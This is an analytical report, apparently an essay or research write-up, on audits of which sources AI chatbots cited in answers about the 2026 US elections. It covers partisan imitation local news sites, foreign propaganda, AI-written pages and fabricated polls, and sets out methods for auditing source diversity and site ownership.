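| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

Each system gave only 24 answers, so the 95% intervals are wide, running from about 51% to 85% for ChatGPT and from 15% to 49% for Grok. Those two probably differ, but the order of the five between them could easily be due to chance. The prompts involved subjects tied to the twelve sites, so 48.2% is not an estimate of how often voters see such citations.

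Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. These shares add up to 48.2%, so no answer cited sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so a search tool would have more of their pages to return.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this problem. It charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and it is launching a news chatbot limited to sources it has rated as reliable, according to Pew Research Center. Anyone can check whether an answer contains a link, so this interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test with prompts that NewsGuard didn't choose.

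NPR found a similar problem with a different set of sites (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). When NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the most detailed published plan, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon calls its articles news, but all 16 of them are about McCann.

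The Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. The security firm VisionHeight identified a group of 37 sites, including these ten, that mostly promote Democrats. ChatGPT cited at least one article from the ten sites in 19 responses, about half of those NPR collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). NPR could not find out who runs the sites.

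This test was also small, and a question about who cares about affordability favors a site built to advertise one candidate's affordability plan. But Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting such sites, so agents don't have to cite them. An agent can also make such a site more convincing, because people who read ChatGPT's answer see only the Beacon's newspaper-like name and not the site itself, where they might notice that every story is about the same man.

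### Why agents did better with foreign propaganda

A few weeks earlier, NPR and NewsGuard had published much more reassuring results. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they started with 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them. For each story, they wrote a neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and a leading one, such as "why did this happen?" In July, they put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

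The chatbots correctly debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. NPR also compared how often each tool failed to challenge a story at all. A search engine counted as failing only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even by this lenient standard, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

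However, the AI tools cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to them, so the chatbots must have done better by contradicting unreliable sources rather than avoiding them. Claude was a partial exception, since it cited state-aligned sources more often in answers where it failed to debunk a story.

The August and autumn results are compatible because they concern different failures. Pro-Kremlin outlets, for example, blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery, and an agent can find reliable reports that contradict such a claim. The Kalamazoo Beacon may have described McCann's plan accurately, which would leave nothing to debunk, but the user wasn't told that the site exists to promote McCann and didn't get a comparable account of his opponent's plan.

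There may also be fewer good alternative sources for a House race. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that his team had found AI tools less accurate on subjects with many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Google objected that the questions in the August test were rare and unrepresentative, a fair criticism of all three tests.

### How fabricated outlets distort the measures

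Fabricated outlets can make an agent's sources look more diverse. Suppose an agent cites five newspapers 20 times each. It then replaces one of them with ten imitation newspapers, all run by the same political group, and cites each imitation twice.

| Measure | Five newspapers | Four newspapers and ten imitations | The same, with the imitations counted as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sources | 5 | 14 | 5 |
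| Effective number | 5 | 7.9 | 5 |
| Concentration (HHI) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Every measure improves, even though an advertiser has replaced a newspaper among the user's sources. Counting the ten imitations as one source removes the apparent gain, but still gives the group's advertising the same weight as a newspaper's reporting.

Lean scores may not cover new sites. Novaknown reports that the Alaska Independent, a left-leaning site in NewsGuard's audit, registered its domain on May 30, 2026, too late for a DomainDemo score. If an auditor excludes the site because it is unrated, citations to it don't affect the agent's average lean. Reliability ratings have the same problem until a rater finds the site.

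Fabricated material can also reach an agent through a well-rated outlet, where checking the domain would not catch it. On October 20, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been inventing its data. By then its polls had appeared in averages from several organizations, including The New York Times. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes how the polls got into AI answers about 15 midterm races.

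### Sources written by AI

AI wrote some of the pages that agents cite. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, sent 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to the public versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified about 16% of the distinct pages as AI-generated, with the highest share for environmental questions.

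Detection errors are unlikely to explain most of that share. If Pangram wrongly flagged 2% of human-written pages and caught every AI-written one, the true share would still be about 14%. But the figure doesn't show that the agents preferred AI-written pages to the others they found, or that the AI-written pages were wrong. Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge that AI-generated text isn't necessarily of low quality.

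The Washington Post examined one such site, the Ballot Brief, in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026). Ben Torres Ezrick, who had worked at Google and Zoom, used AI agents to compile the site's profiles of thousands of candidates, and he hoped chatbots would read the site. The Post asked six companies' chatbots for a voter guide for one address in each of about 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers and Copilot in 75%.

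The Post found many mistakes on the site. One profile credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error. Another profile combined two candidates named Robert Garcia. Unlike the Kalamazoo Beacon, the Ballot Brief covers many candidates, so the main concern is accuracy. However, one person controls what it publishes about all of them. Ezrick said he aimed for accuracy and changed how the site worked after seeing the Post's findings.

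After the Post told OpenAI about the results, ChatGPT's rate of citing the Ballot Brief fell from 22% to 4% in a second round of tests. OpenAI said it acts on problems that people report. Another possible cause is that Ballotpedia, an established reference site with about 90 staff, had been accidentally blocking ChatGPT and lifted the block at around the same time. ChatGPT may have relied on the Ballot Brief partly because it couldn't read Ballotpedia, which is better known. Claude, by contrast, used voter guides from nonprofits in the first round but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second.

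### Finding out who runs a site

An auditor can start investigating an unrated site by looking for its owner in the site's privacy policy and in company records. According to The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* (2026), a handful of conservative sites with names such as The Angeleno disclosed deep in their privacy policies that they were projects of Lincoln Media. NewsGuard's analysts found that American Independent Media, the nonprofit behind a group of progressive sites, had incorporated five days before those sites went online.

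Advertisements are another source of site names. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* used disclosures in Meta's advertisements to connect One Nation, a group aligned with Republicans, to at least six sites in states with important Senate races, including the Alaska Navigator.

Auditors should judge a site's age by its domain registration, not by the dates on its articles. The Navigator, for example, contained an article dated January 2026, but its domain registration dates from March 20. The site's source code revealed that someone had added the article with FakerPress, a tool for generating dummy content. Age alone is weak evidence of whether a site is a real newsroom, because a real newsroom can be new and a political group can buy an old domain.

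Connections between sites are often easier to find than the sites' owners. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) describes at least 51 sites that followed one template, mixing local sports and attractions with political stories that favored Democrats. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pink slime network gets $1.6M election boost from PACs* traced a conservative network through its shared web hosting and through payments from PACs, the committees that raise and spend money on US elections.

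Newspaper chains also share templates and servers, so an auditor also needs evidence from the content. The Beacon's 16 articles about one candidate are much stronger evidence than its web design. The auditor can then group the connected sites before calculating diversity, even if nobody knows who runs them, as with the Beacon's network.

These checks take time, and an agent may cite thousands of unrated domains, so it would make sense to check the most frequently cited ones first and then a random sample of the rest. Reporting citations to sites with no identifiable owner as a separate category would be more informative than dropping them.

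### Repeated questions and real accounts

The sudden changes in ChatGPT's and Claude's use of the Ballot Brief show how quickly a single audit can go out of date. Gardner also found that social media had received more citations than campaign websites overall, but in October campaign websites received about two and a half times as many as social media.

The LLM Election Observatory, a public dashboard from MIT, can detect such changes because it repeats a fixed set of questions every few days. Abazorius (2026) explains in *Q&A* that its team also varies the user's location, party and identity, and asks about subjects ranging from election certification to news coverage. The Observatory tracks the chatbots' sources as well as their answers, according to MIT News' *What AI chatbots are saying about the midterms*. Repeating the questions can show when an agent began citing a site, but it can't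 show why the agent did so.

The Observatory simulates its users, but in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers describe an audit with 160 real ChatGPT users in five states during the last four days of the campaign. Each participant asked the same questions from their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The difference between the two answers without memory measured noise, as duplicate accounts did in earlier audits of Google.

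Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favoring Democrats) to +3 (favoring Republicans) without knowing whether ChatGPT had used its memory. In preliminary results, turning memory on moved answers slightly toward the user's own party, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

The researchers found no substantial difference in sources and concluded that the slant came from what the answers emphasized, so an audit of citations would have missed it. Hagar found that a memory about a favorite publisher strongly affected citations, but the two studies handled memory differently. Hagar wrote the memories and placed one in front of each question, while ChatGPT determined what to store about these participants and when to use it. Few of them may have told ChatGPT which newspapers they like.

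### Effects on voters

None of these audits measured whether an agent's sources changed what voters believed or how they voted. The researchers and journalists asked the questions themselves or assigned them, and recorded the agents' answers and citations.

Even the number of voters who ask such questions is uncertain. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on the wording. Website owners' figures don't measure the number of voters either. Ezrick told the Post that Microsoft's AI systems had referred to the Ballot Brief more than 680,000 times in 30 days, but one user request can lead to several searches, and researchers' tests are hard to tell apart from voters' questions.

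Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House race, 10% of them ask an agent about the candidates, and half of those receive an answer that cites an imitation newspaper. If the citation changes one vote in 100 among these 15,000 voters, it changes 150 votes. The audits help estimate only one of these numbers, the share of answers that cite such a site, and only if voters ask the same questions as the auditors. To estimate the share of voters who change their vote, researchers could randomly assign voters to read answers to the same question based on different sources, then ask which candidate they support.
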